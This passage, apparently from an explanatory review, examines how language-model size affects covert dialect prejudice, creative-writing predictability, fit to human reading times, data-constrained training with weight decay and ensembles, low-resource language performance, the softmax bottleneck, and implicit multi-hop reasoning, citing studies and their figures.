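| RoBERTa | 130 million | 0.118 | −0.058 |
| RoBERTa | 360 million | 0.166 | −0.090 |
| T5 | 60 million | 0.005 | 0.088 |
| T5 | 220 million | 0.074 | −0.002 |
| T5 | 770 million | 0.073 | −0.011 |
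| T5 | 2.8 billion | 0.113 | −0.091 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.153 | 0.135 |
| GPT-3.5 | about 175 billion | 0.187 | −0.119 |

(The preprint lists RoBERTa's sizes as 1.3 and 3.6 million, an evident misprint.)

The models within each of the GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 families share a design and training data and differ mainly in size. In T5, covert prejudice rose from almost nothing and overt prejudice fell as the models grew, which fits the headline result well. RoBERTa showed the same pattern, but it has only two sizes. In GPT-2, neither measure showed a clear trend over a 13-fold increase in size. The overt scores also varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of around 0.1 for most models, so small differences in these scores mean little.

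GPT-3.5 is the only model in the study's largest size class, and unlike its predecessor, GPT-3, it was trained with human feedback. GPT-3 has the highest overt strength in the table, so GPT-3.5's low overt score probably comes from human feedback and not from size. The rise in covert prejudice does not depend on human feedback in the same way, because GPT-3 already scored higher on it than any GPT-2 or T5 model. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly in covert strength (p = 0.3).

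The adjectives changed in a similar way. When the prompt mentioned race, GPT-3's top five adjectives for African Americans included "aggressive" and "lazy", while GPT-3.5's were all positive, led by "brilliant" and "passionate". On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the average rose from −0.22 to 1.05. (The *Nature* version omits the minus sign, but its test statistic fits the negative value.) When the prompt gave only the dialect, both models' top adjectives were negative, and the average rose only slightly, from −1.15 to −1.03.

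One explanation, suggested by Hofmann and colleagues, is that developers filter openly racist text out of the training data and use human feedback to discourage what remains, but do nothing comparable about dialect prejudice because fewer people recognise it. Larger models' better processing of AAE text may also contribute. Perplexity on that text fell from 460 to 296 across the GPT-2 sizes. A model that can barely process a dialect cannot associate much with it, which may be why the smallest T5 scored close to zero.

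The researchers also tested whether dialect affected decisions. They asked models to judge a defendant with a single tweet as the only evidence. The models chose conviction for 68.7% of the AAE texts and 62.1% of the SAE texts. The gap was widest for GPT-3.5 (52.5% against 34.5%) and GPT-4 (49.8% against 35.3%), though these models differ from the others in many ways besides size. For a defendant who had committed first-degree murder, the models chose a death sentence over a life sentence for 27.7% of the AAE texts and 22.8% of the SAE texts. They also matched speakers of AAE with less prestigious jobs. After further tests with Appalachian English and noisy text, the researchers rejected a general bias against non-standard writing as the explanation.

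The newest model in the study is a 2023 version of GPT-4, and the trials were artificial, so the results are weak evidence of how prejudiced current models are. But they show that a model can score low for overt prejudice without scoring low for covert prejudice. An employer who tests a model by changing only the names on job applications could miss a bias against the dialect an applicant writes in.

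### Predictability in creative writing

Readers often find stories by language models predictable. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, compared 28 models with authors published in *The New Yorker* and with professional writers at a workshop. Each model received a story up to a certain sentence and wrote a continuation of the same length as the author's next sentence. The same model then scored both continuations. Two of the measures matter most here:

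- *Unpredictability* is the average of −ln p over the tokens of the continuation, the same formula as the training loss. Sui reports the author's value divided by the model's.
- *Dependence on context* is the average of ln p with the earlier story in view, minus the average without it. A high value means that the continuation follows predictably from what came before. Its technical name is pointwise mutual information.

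The human authors' sentences were 2.03 to 3.90 times as unpredictable as the models' own. These ratios greatly exaggerate the difference, because a model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns a high probability, so its own text scores as predictable. When Sui used Llama 3.1 8B to score continuations by four other models, the ratio fell to between 1.02 and 1.16.

The result for dependence on context held up better in the same check on *The New Yorker* stories. Given the earlier story, a typical token in the author's sentence became about 3.7 times as likely, compared with 5.6 to 6.9 times in the four models' sentences, which stayed closer to what the story had already suggested.

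Models can be compared by size within three families. The figures are the ratios of unpredictability for *The New Yorker* stories, as scored by each model itself. A higher ratio means a larger gap between author and model.

| Family | Parameters | Base model | Post-trained model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 2.18 | 3.01 | 38% |
| OLMo 2 | 13 billion | 2.19 | 2.48 | 13% |
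| OLMo 2 | 32 billion | 2.15 | 2.32 | 8% |
| OLMo 3 | 7 billion | 2.20 | 3.30 | 50% |
| OLMo 3 | 32 billion | 2.15 | 2.99 | 39% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 2.21 | 3.90 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 2.15 | 3.29 | 53% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 2.33 | 3.60 | 55% |

Among base models, size made almost no difference. Post-training widened the gap in all three families, but by less in the largest models than in the smallest. The improvement with size was not steady in Gemma 3, which did slightly worse at 27 billion parameters than at 12 billion. Post-training left the ratio almost unchanged in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B, so developers can avoid most of this widening without adding parameters.

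The ratio does not show whether a large post-trained model is itself less predictable than a small one. That depends on the model's unpredictability on its own text, which is also the figure most relevant to variety. If a model considers only a few continuations likely, repeated attempts will tend to resemble one another. Sui's figures for this are perplexities, so a higher number means less predictable text:

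| Family | Sizes compared | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 7 and 32 billion | 3.03 → 2.82 | 2.48 → 2.64 |
| OLMo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | 3.21 → 2.98 | 2.48 → 2.41 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 and 27 billion | 3.14 → 2.69 | 2.14 → 2.10 |

The larger post-trained model spread its choices more widely than the smaller one only in OLMo 2. In the other two families, post-training removed less variety from the larger models mainly because their base models were less varied to begin with. Users therefore have little reason to expect more varied stories from a larger chatbot in the same family.

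Larger size helped somewhat more with dependence on context. From the smallest to the largest base model, the gap between author and model narrowed from 1.70 to 1.55 in OLMo 2, from 1.81 to 1.66 in OLMo 3 and from 2.06 to 1.78 in Gemma 3. Among post-trained models, the gap narrowed in both OLMo families but not in Gemma 3.

The study does not measure variety directly, because it examines one continuation at a time and does not count how many different plots a model produces. Greater unpredictability also does not guarantee better writing, since random words would be highly unpredictable too. In the study, unpredictability correlated only weakly with an automated score for writing quality, at about 0.07 for human authors' sentences and 0.11 for the models'.

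### Surprisal and human reading times

People read a word faster when they can predict it from the context. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, measure predictability with surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ p

Here p is the probability of the word given the words before it. The quantity is measured in bits, and each halving of p adds one bit. Apart from the base of the logarithm, it is the penalty for one prediction in a model's training. *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (2023) found that each extra bit adds about 2 to 4 milliseconds to the time a reader spends on a word.

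Researchers usually calculate surprisal from a language model's probabilities. At first, models that predicted text better also gave surprisal values that matched reading times better, but that trend reversed in larger transformers. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used two sets of English reading times. One came from 181 people reading stories at their own pace, and the other from ten people whose eye movements were tracked as they read newspaper editorials.

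The researchers predicted reading times from simple properties such as word length and position in the sentence, then added each model's surprisal and measured how much the prediction improved. In every family and on both datasets, the smallest model gave the largest improvement, and the improvement shrank with each increase in model size.

The mismatch was greatest on names, other nouns and adjectives. Larger models give especially low surprisal to words such as "Presley" after "Elvis", but people still take time to read them. On the most affected groups of words, surprisal typically differed by more than 2 bits between the smallest and largest models. At 2 to 4 milliseconds per bit, that corresponds to roughly 4 to 8 milliseconds of reading time.

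### Why larger models match readers less well

Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, traced the effect to rare words. They added the Pythia family and two more sets of reading times, and divided the words into five equal groups by frequency. The decline with size was steepest in the rarest fifth on all four datasets. The larger models predicted these words much better than the smaller ones, so the resulting reading-time estimates were too short.

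Larger models did better on rare words partly because they made more use of distant context. When the researchers hid all but the most recent words, surprisal rose more in the larger models. The capacity that helps a large model remember obscure facts could also help it predict obscure words, often better than a human reader could.

The Pythia models also show when the difference appears. After 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, surprisal hardly depended on model size. From 2,000 steps on, the larger models had lower surprisal, and by the end of training the gap between sizes was widest on the rarest words. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, had found that most models match reading times best after about 2 billion tokens, and concluded that the later decline was mainly due to the huge amount of training text.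 Their 2022 study had suggested that parameter count might matter more beyond a certain amount of text. The Pythia results fit both views, because extra parameters did little harm until the models had seen enough text to use them.

A more recent explanation is that readers rely on simpler statistics than large models do. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading times mostly reflect how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. Their main theoretical argument is that the eyes may move on before the reader has fully combined the earlier words into a meaning. A reader typically spends less than 250 milliseconds on a word, but the brain response associated with activating a word's meaning occurs 300 to 500 milliseconds after the word appears.

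To test this, they counted words and word sequences in text collections of up to trillions of tokens and compared the counts with eye-tracking data for 2,449 words. Single-word and word-pair frequencies correlated most strongly with reading times, and the correlation weakened as sequences got longer. Larger text collections did not weaken the correlation for single words and pairs. They then examined ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at different points in training. The models' surprisal generally matched reading times best when it most resembled these simple counts.

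This explanation is compatible with the one based on rare words, since a model that relies on simple counts assigns low probability to rare words. It also explains why the match peaks so early in training. However, the evidence is correlational, and because common words also tend to be short, simple correlations do not separate the effects of frequency and length. Michaelov and Levy do not claim that readers ignore wider context altogether, and they expect it to matter more in sentences that psychologists write to be hard to process.

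Whether the mismatch is a defect depends on the use. For writing, answering questions or completing text, a model should predict rare words as well as it can, even if no human reader could do the same. For estimating how hard a passage is to read, or simulating a reader, low surprisal on rare words is an error. For example, a psychologist who uses a large model to account for predictability might find that people still read names more slowly than expected. The psychologist might then credit the delay to a special process for names, when the model has only underestimated how surprising they are to people. Oh and Schuler therefore advise against choosing the largest available model by default, and recommend including surprisal from smaller models in such comparisons.

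## When there is too little training data for the parameters

A larger model can also do worse because it has too little text to learn from, which can happen in three ways. A developer with a fixed computing budget must train a larger model on fewer tokens. A developer with a fixed collection of text must repeat it to keep training. And a training set of trillions of tokens can still include very little text in a particular language, so a larger model has little from which to learn that language.

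### The trade between parameters and tokens

By the 6ND rule, a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations lets a model of 100 million parameters train on 10 billion tokens, and a model of 300 million on only 3.3 billion. Tripling the size therefore cuts the tokens per parameter ninefold, from 100 to 11. The scaling law with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants predicts the loss for several ways of spending this budget:

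| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 33.3 billion | 1,111 | 3.32 |
| 100 million | 10 billion | 100 | 3.07 |
| 300 million | 3.3 billion | 11 | 3.05 |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 | 3.24 |

Three of these rows fall somewhat outside the range of the training runs used to fit the constants, so the shape of the curve is more reliable than the exact losses. As in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, loss falls with model size and then rises, and here it is lowest at about 200 million parameters. If the model with 1 billion parameters also had 10 billion tokens, the same formula would give it a loss of 2.63, the lowest in the group, but training it would take ten times as much compute.

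### Knowledge and code at a fixed budget

The best way to split a compute budget between model size and training tokens depends on what the model is for. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. At each budget, they varied size and tokens together, measured the loss on the correct answers to questions from 19 datasets, and fitted a parabola to find the size with the lowest loss. They compared this size with the one that Meta's Llama 3 scaling law recommends for text in general.

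For knowledge questions, the best size was larger than the recommended one, especially at small budgets. For code, it was smaller, so a developer who mainly wants a coding model should use more of the budget for training tokens. The researchers formed this hypothesis on one set of tests and confirmed it on another.

The difference could have come from the training data, which was 58% knowledge-rich documents and 20% code. To check, Roberts and colleagues varied the mix at the smallest budget and trained 16 models on each version. Adding code raised the best size for code, and adding knowledge-rich text raised the best size for knowledge, though less clearly. But with equal shares of each, knowledge still required more parameters than code. The best sizes matched only when the mix contained about 2.1 times as much code as knowledge-rich text. Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are harder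 to compress than code, which fits the evidence that factual recall depends heavily on storage.

The result also affects how developers choose a model's size, because they usually pick the size with the lowest loss on a sample of general text. At the smallest budget, the best size differed by more than 30% depending on whether the sample came from web pages or code. At the three largest budgets, the difference was still above 10%, but Meta's researchers had found that the loss curves flatten as budgets grow, so choosing the wrong size raises the loss less.

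The experiments with different mixes cover only one small budget, and coding ability is an imperfect measure of general reasoning. The study gives no reason to think that extra parameters harm coding ability. A model that is too large for its budget has stopped training too early, and more tokens would normally improve it.

### Repeating a small collection of text

More computing power does not help in the same way if the text runs out. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power developers use for pre-training has grown about fourfold a year. The obvious response is to train on the same text again. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier research found up to about four epochs, or passes through the text, to be nearly as useful as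 fresh text.

With too many epochs, the model overfits, which means it learns details of the training examples that do not help with new ones. Researchers detect this by measuring the validation loss, which is the loss on text that the model has not seen. When a model overfits, the validation loss rises while the training loss keeps falling.

Kim and colleagues studied how well a model can do with only 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computing power. They first used a standard recipe, choosing the best learning rate and number of epochs for each of four model sizes from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million one, and the tenfold increase in size lowered validation loss by less than 0.1. The largest model had only 0.14 tokens per parameter, about 1/140 of the roughly 20 implied by Hoffmann and colleagues' results.

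The reversal was small, a difference of about 0.02 in loss between the two largest models, while repeated runs of a 300-million-parameter model varied with a standard deviation of about 0.008. The 1.4-billion-parameter model also had an unusual shape, with 16 layers where the smaller model had 24. But two more models, with 1.5 and 3.2 billion parameters and more consistent proportions, also overfitted. When all four original sizes trained for exactly four epochs, the larger models had lower training loss but higher validation loss, as overfitting would produce.

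### Stronger weight decay

Kim and colleagues then changed one more setting, and the reversal disappeared. Weight decay is a form of regularisation, the general name for methods that discourage a model from fitting its training examples too closely. It pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step:

new value = old value − η × (u + λ × old value)

Here u is the adjustment computed from the training text, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. A parameter stays large only if these adjustments keep moving it in the same direction. Patterns that recur throughout the text produce such adjustments, but the peculiarities of a single passage mostly do not, so they are harder for the model to memorise.

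The usual value of λ is 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.001, a parameter that receives no other adjustments then loses 0.01% of its value at each step and takes about 6,900 steps to halve. Eight epochs of Kim and colleagues' data take about 6,400 steps, so the usual setting has little effect in such a short run. With λ at 3.2, the parameter halves in about 220 steps, well within a single epoch.

The best value of λ rose with size, up to 32 times the usual one. The table shows average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of science and everyday physical knowledge, with a standard error of about 0.7 points:

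| Parameters | Best λ | Accuracy with λ = 0.1 | Accuracy with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 54.4% | 55.1% |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 55.3% | 58.4% |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 53.4% | 60.0% |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 54.1% | 60.7% |

With the usual setting, accuracy hardly depended on size. With the best setting for each size, it rose at every step. Validation loss also fell steadily, and the researchers fitted it with a formula in which N is in billions of parameters:

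L(N) = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.431

This gives a loss of 3.60 at 300 million parameters and 3.47 at 1.4 billion. The measured loss at 300 million was about 3.58, a difference small enough to come from rounding in the 0.05. The constant 3.431 is the lowest loss this recipe could reach on these 200 million tokens with any number of parameters, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model is already within 0.04 of it. Adding parameters no longer raises the loss, but it cannot make up for having too little text.

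The best loss with the usual recipe was 3.75. That recipe would need about 2.1 times as much text to match the regularised 1.4-billion-parameter model.

The formula fits almost perfectly, but it has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only four data points. Its predictions for the later models, with 1.5 and 3.2 billion parameters, are a better test, and they were within 0.005 and 0.008 of the actual loss. This is good evidence that loss does not start to rise in that range, but weaker evidence for the exact limit, because the larger model's loss is only 0.015 above the limit according to the formula. Kim and colleagues describe their limits as rough estimates.

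An experimenter who copied settings from a small model, or compared runs halfway through, could easily miss the improvement, or even conclude that the larger models were worse. When Kim and colleagues used the smallest model's best weight decay at every size, loss no longer fell steadily as models grew. Runs with strong weight decay also look worse than the others for much of training and overtake them only near the end.

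Later research supports the importance of weight decay. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) added an overfitting penalty to the standard scaling law, with a single coefficient for its strength. Setting weight decay (λ) to 1.0 cut that coefficient by about 70%. They also found that beyond a certain number of repetitions, adding parameters is a better use of extra computing power than adding epochs. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that randomly masking part of the input helps further, even with strong weight decay. It also reports that the standard law describes training on repeated text poorly, and that a law coupling the effects of model size and data fits better.

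### Several small models in place of one large one

When text is scarce, a single larger model may not be the best use of extra parameters. Kim and colleagues also tested ensembles, which combine several models, each trained from different random starting values and with the text in a different order. To predict the next token, the ensemble averages the models' scores for every token in the vocabulary.

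As the researchers added models of 300 million parameters to an ensemble, its loss fell towards an estimated limit of 3.34, compared with 3.43 for a single model of unlimited size. With three models, or 900 million parameters in total, the ensemble's loss was already below the single model's limit. Ensembles did better when each member overfitted slightly. The researchers estimated a limit of 3.17 by extrapolating both the number and the size of the members. The best ensemble they trained had five members of 1.4 billion parameters each and averaged 64.4% on the three tests.

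The researchers explain this with a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li. Training data often contain several clues to the same answer, and a single model tends to learn only one of them, while separately trained models learn different ones. In an early experiment, ten models trained jointly as one system improved on a single model by only 0.02, so the benefit seems to depend on separate training.

Users do not have to run every model in an ensemble to get most of its benefit. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight models, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mix of that text and the original text. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best 300-million model trained in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy was 62.2%, slightly above the 60.7% of the single 1.4-billion model. When a single 300-million model generated the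 text instead, a new model of the same size still reached a loss of about 3.43.

These gains took a lot of computing power. The model that learned from the ensemble processed 33.4 billion tokens, including repeats, ten times as many as the ordinary model. All the experiments were small by current standards, though the advantages persisted when the researchers increased the original text to 1.6 billion tokens.

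### Inferring missing facts

Overfitting could do more harm when a model must infer something the training data don't state. In *Do Larger Language Models Imply Better Reasoning?*, Wang, Panda and colleagues (2025) tested this on FB15K-237, a knowledge graph with 310,116 facts about 14,505 entities. They replaced all names with random codes so that the names could give no hints, and trained models of different sizes from scratch on the facts. The models then had to complete 1,000 facts that were missing from the training data, choosing from ten options for each. For example, a model that has learned that A is B's father and B is C's father should infer that A is C's grandfather.

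The models saw each training fact about 30 times. Training loss fell with every increase in size, but the loss on missing facts fell at first and then rose. Accuracy dropped only slightly in the larger models.

Loss and accuracy can diverge because loss also depends on how confident a model is. Suppose two models get the same questions wrong, but one gives the right option a probability of 10% on those questions and the other only 1%. They have the same accuracy, but the loss on each wrong answer is 2.3 for the first and 4.6 for the second.

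Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar divergence in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B further on mathematics problems. Between the third and tenth epochs, its perplexity on the reference solutions to new problems rose severalfold, while its accuracy on the same test rose slightly, from 75.6% to 76.4%. One likely reason is that a model can reach the right answer by a different route from the reference solution. The overfitting still reduced average accuracy on six less familiar tests, from 60.2% to 58.1%.

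### The best size for a knowledge graph

Wang and colleagues also generated artificial graphs from logical rules, so that they could change one property at a time. The best model size rose with the number of facts, entities and types of relation, but hardly changed with the number of rules. To combine these properties into one measure of complexity, they defined graph search entropy:

H = n × (log λ₁ + h)

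Here n is the number of entities. The term log λ₁ is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of the table of links between entities, and it measures how many routes are open to someone moving through the graph at random. The last term, h, is the uncertainty about the next link's relation type.

The best size rose by about 124 parameters for each extra bit of this entropy. A straight-line fit explained 85% of the variance across the artificial graphs and came close to predicting the best size for FB15K-237. Its slope corresponds to about 0.008 bits per parameter, far below the roughly 2 bits per parameter that networks can store as plain facts. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is based on how hard a graph is to search and the second on how much information the facts contain.

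The experiment did little to prevent large models from overfitting. It used no weight decay and the same learning rate for every model size. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that larger models would need much stronger regularisation in such a setting.

The researchers also changed their interpretation of the best size between versions of the paper. In the 2025 version, they stressed that too many parameters can impair reasoning. In the final version, for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, they instead define the optimum as the smallest model that can reach the lowest loss. Larger models can match it if training stops in time. On this reading, 124 parameters per bit is a minimum rather than an upper limit. The researchers caution that results from training on bare facts do not carry over directly to models trained on ordinary text.

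### Whether size itself causes the reversals

A larger network can usually imitate a smaller one of the same design by setting its extra parameters to zero. Some set of parameter values therefore makes the larger network at least as good as the smaller one, and if it does worse, training has failed to find them. The practical test is to give each size enough data and its own best training settings, and see whether the larger network still does worse.

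Kim and colleagues' reversal disappeared in this test, so the training recipe caused it. The recipe probably caused Wang and colleagues' reversal too, since stopping training earlier is enough to let the larger models catch up, but nobody has repeated that experiment with weight decay tuned for each size. The rise in loss at a fixed budget comes from choosing to train on fewer tokens.

Size still matters indirectly, because a larger network can memorise more of a small dataset and is more sensitive to poor settings. A developer who has little text and lacks the resources to tune a large model may be right to choose a smaller one.

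There is little reason to expect that making a language model much larger would reverse overfitting without better settings. Such a recovery would be an example of double descent, in which test loss falls with size, rises, and then falls again. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models scale, possibly because standard training methods already prevent the rise. Kim and colleagues found that with the best regularisation, loss falls steadily as size increases, and statistical theory for simpler models predicts the same.

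### Languages with little training text

Even a model that has trained on an enormous amount of text may have seen little in some languages. Haj Ahmed and Grissom (2026), in *ADAGE*, gave 14 open models short stories in Arabic, Amharic and Japanese and asked which of four proverbs fitted each one. They compared the results with an existing English test that offers five proverbs. Two families have five sizes each:

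| Model | English | Arabic | Amharic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 57.4% | 44.7% | 29.6% | 38% |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.8% | 58.1% | 25.8% | 77% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.8% | 65.5% | 28.9% | 77% |
| Qwen3 14B | 82.5% | 66.4% | 32.4% | 91% |
| Qwen3 32B | 82.0% | 67.4% | 30.7% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 18.4% | 24.5% | 24.0% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 32.0% | 30.0% | 27.8% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.4% | 50.6% | 30.3% | 55% |
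| Gemma 3 12B | 81.3% | 65.3% | 39.2% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.0% | 70.1% | 41.3% | 86% |
| Random guessing | 20% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

In Arabic, Qwen3 gained 20.8 percentage points from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters but only 1.9 from 8 to 32 billion. With 1,222 questions, the 1.9-point gain could be due to chance. The plateau is also weak evidence of a shortage of Arabic text, because Qwen3 gained only 2.2 points in English over the same range. Its scores may have levelled off on this kind of task in general. Gemma 3 gained more in Arabic than in English between its two largest sizes.

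Amharic is a better candidate for missing coverage. Twelve of the 14 models scored between 24% and 33%, close to chance, including several that did well in English. Their mistakes also resembled guesses, spread almost evenly over the wrong options. In Arabic, the models were most often misled by a proverb that the researchers had chosen for its similarity to the right one. Haj Ahmed and Grissom conclude that size helps only after a model has reached a minimum competence in the language.

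Gemma 3 is an exception, since its Amharic score rose with size, from 24.0% to 41.3%. A larger model may make better use of the little Amharic it has seen, but the different sizes may also have been trained differently. Haj Ahmed and Grissom did not measure how much Amharic any of the models had trained on, so the link to missing text is an inference.

Poor questions probably do not explain the low results, though the test might account for some of the difficulty. A language model wrote the stories, and automatic checks flagged 35% of the Amharic questions, compared with 4% of the Arabic ones, partly because the checking models had trouble with Amharic. Leaving out the flagged questions changed the scores of the five best models by at most 1.3 points.

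Cohere's Aya models show how much training can matter at a fixed size. In Arabic, Aya Expanse 8B scored 53.5%, 9.1 points above the earlier Aya 8B and only 1 point below the earlier Aya 35B. In Amharic, both 8B models scored about 25%, the same as guessing.

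## Where the parameters are added: width, depth and experts

Models with equal parameter counts can have different abilities, because the parameters can go into wider layers, more layers or more experts. The usual formula, 12 × (number of layers) × (width)², gives about 604 million parameters both for a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,024 and for one with 12 layers and a width of 2,048. The deeper model can carry out more operations in sequence, while the wider one can represent more about each token at once. A mixture-of-experts model can have the same total but use only a fraction of its parameters for each token.

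### Width and the range of possible predictions

A transformer's last layer produces one vector for the token it is about to predict. The output layer multiplies this vector by a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives every token a score. The softmax function then raises e to each score and divides each result by their total to give probabilities that add up to 1.

All the scores a model can give fit into one large table, with a row for each context and a column for each token:

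L = HWᵀ

Each row of H is the final vector for one context, and each row of W is the stored vector for one token. Both matrices have d columns, where d is the model's width. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A product of two matrices cannot have a higher rank than either of them, so the rank of L is at most d, even if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

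A model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four words shows the effect. Suppose that these are the true probabilities in three contexts:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| Context 2 | 45% | 5% | 45% | 5% |
| Context 3 | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% |

The likely words need scores ln(45/5) = 2.20 higher than the unlikely ones. Getting contexts 1 and 2 exactly right takes up both of the model's dimensions, so its scores in any other context must be a weighted sum of its scores in these two. (It can also add a constant to all four scores, but softmax cancels that out.) With weights x and y, the scores are 2.20(x + y) for A, 2.20x for B, 2.20y for C and 0 for D. In context 3, A and D should be equally likely, so x + y must be 0. But then B and C have opposite scores, and at least one of them is as likely as D or more so. The model therefore cannot make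 A and D the two most likely words, however long it trains, although a model with a width of 3 could.

Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that a width of 2 is enough for a model to give the most likely token in every context its correct probability, to any desired precision and with a vocabulary of any size. A narrow width therefore forces errors only in the probabilities of the other tokens.

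### Late declines in narrow models

The bottleneck may explain why some small models get worse towards the end of training. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, measured the loss of the Pythia models at many points in training. In models of up to 410 million parameters, the loss fell and then rose again. They used text from the models' own training data, so ordinary overfitting cannot explain the rise. The model with 160 million parameters also got worse on standard tests:

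| Test | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| StoryCloze (ending of a story) | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 46.5% | 43.2% |

The researchers also fitted a scaling law to the larger Pythia models and used it to predict the final loss of the smaller ones. The smaller models' actual loss was on average 8% higher than predicted.

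To link the decline to width, the researchers tracked how evenly the output layer used its dimensions. In the small models, use became more and more even, as if the layer were running out of room, until a single dimension abruptly came to dominate at about the time performance fell. The larger models did not show this pattern. In a more direct test, the researchers retrained only the output layer of several finished models, including one with 7 billion parameters, with a cap on the layer's rank. Performance dropped noticeably once the cap was below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model.

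The evidence that the bottleneck causes the late decline is mostly correlational, and it comes from one model family. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters has a width of 1,024, slightly above the threshold, yet its loss also rose. OPT-125M, a similarly small model from another family, lacked one of the warning signs, and Godey and colleagues do not claim that all small models decline. The bottleneck limits small models, and extra width relieves it, so a score that falls during a small model's training is not evidence that larger models get worse.

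Width may continue to help well above 1,000. Godey and Artzi trained eight models, each with six layers and a width of 4,096, but capped the rank of the output layer at a different value in each, from 32 to 4,096. Loss fell with every increase in the cap. The model with the highest cap needed 700 million tokens to match the loss that the model with the lowest cap reached after 11 billion. Even the last doubling, from 2,048 to 4,096, raised the average test score by 0.55 points. Unlike the earlier test, this one applied the cap throughout training, which may be why the gains continued to higher ranks.

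Godey and Artzi attribute the gains to how the model learns. The correction to each token's score must pass back through the output layer to reach the rest of the model, and they found that 95% to 99% of its magnitude does not get through. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, disputes that this causes the harm. In a model with a width of 96, halving the rank of only the returning signal raised the loss by 0.059, while halving the rank of the output layer raised it by 0.180. Limiting the scores the model can produce therefore seems to matter more than limiting the returning signal. The part of the correction that does not get through still trains the output layer, and removing it there raised the loss of an even smaller model by 0.63.

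Murugan also found a flaw in a supporting experiment by Godey and Artzi. Their models failed to learn a trivial language, in which each sequence repeats one symbol, when the vocabulary had 131,072 symbols. Godey and Artzi calculated that each symbol occurred about 300 times in training, but Murugan calculated that these occurrences came from only about five sequences per symbol, so the models may have had too few examples. Murugan's models had at most 2.26 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of Godey and Artzi's, so the size of each effect could differ in larger models. Both explanations imply that a wider output layer helps.

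### Depth and reasoning without written steps

Depth limits how many operations a model can perform one after another. Each layer can use only the results of earlier layers, so a model that has to answer immediately must fit all its intermediate steps into a single pass through its layers. To name the teacher of Jennifer's instructor, for example, it must first identify the instructor and then that person's teacher.

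Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, using 500 invented people and 20 relations, such as "teacher" and "instructor". They trained the smallest GPT-2 design from scratch on all the individual facts and some of the possible questions, then asked it new questions. The table shows accuracy by the number of steps in the question. Cells are blank where there were too few different questions.

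| Training questions | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 99.9% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 40,000 | | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| 100,000 | | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 200,000 | | 94.6% | 3.7% |
| 400,000 | | 100% | 4.0% |
| 1 million | | | 6.3% |
| 2 million | | | 100% |

Each extra step multiplied the required number of questions by about ten. With half as many people and relations, the increases were about fivefold and fourfold. The requirement grows mainly because the number of possible combinations per person rises from 20² = 400 for two steps to 20⁴ = 160,000 for four. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps, 20,000 questions were enough for the four-step task. Teaching the model two-step, then three-step, then four-step questions cut the requirement for four steps from 2 million to 100,000.

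The trained model identified the people in the chain one after another in successive layers. Yao and colleagues showed this by replacing the model's internal vector at one layer with the vector from a question that differed in only one intermediate person. Changing the first person had the largest effect in the first layer, changing the second had its effect mainly in layers two and three, and changing later people had its effect in later layers.

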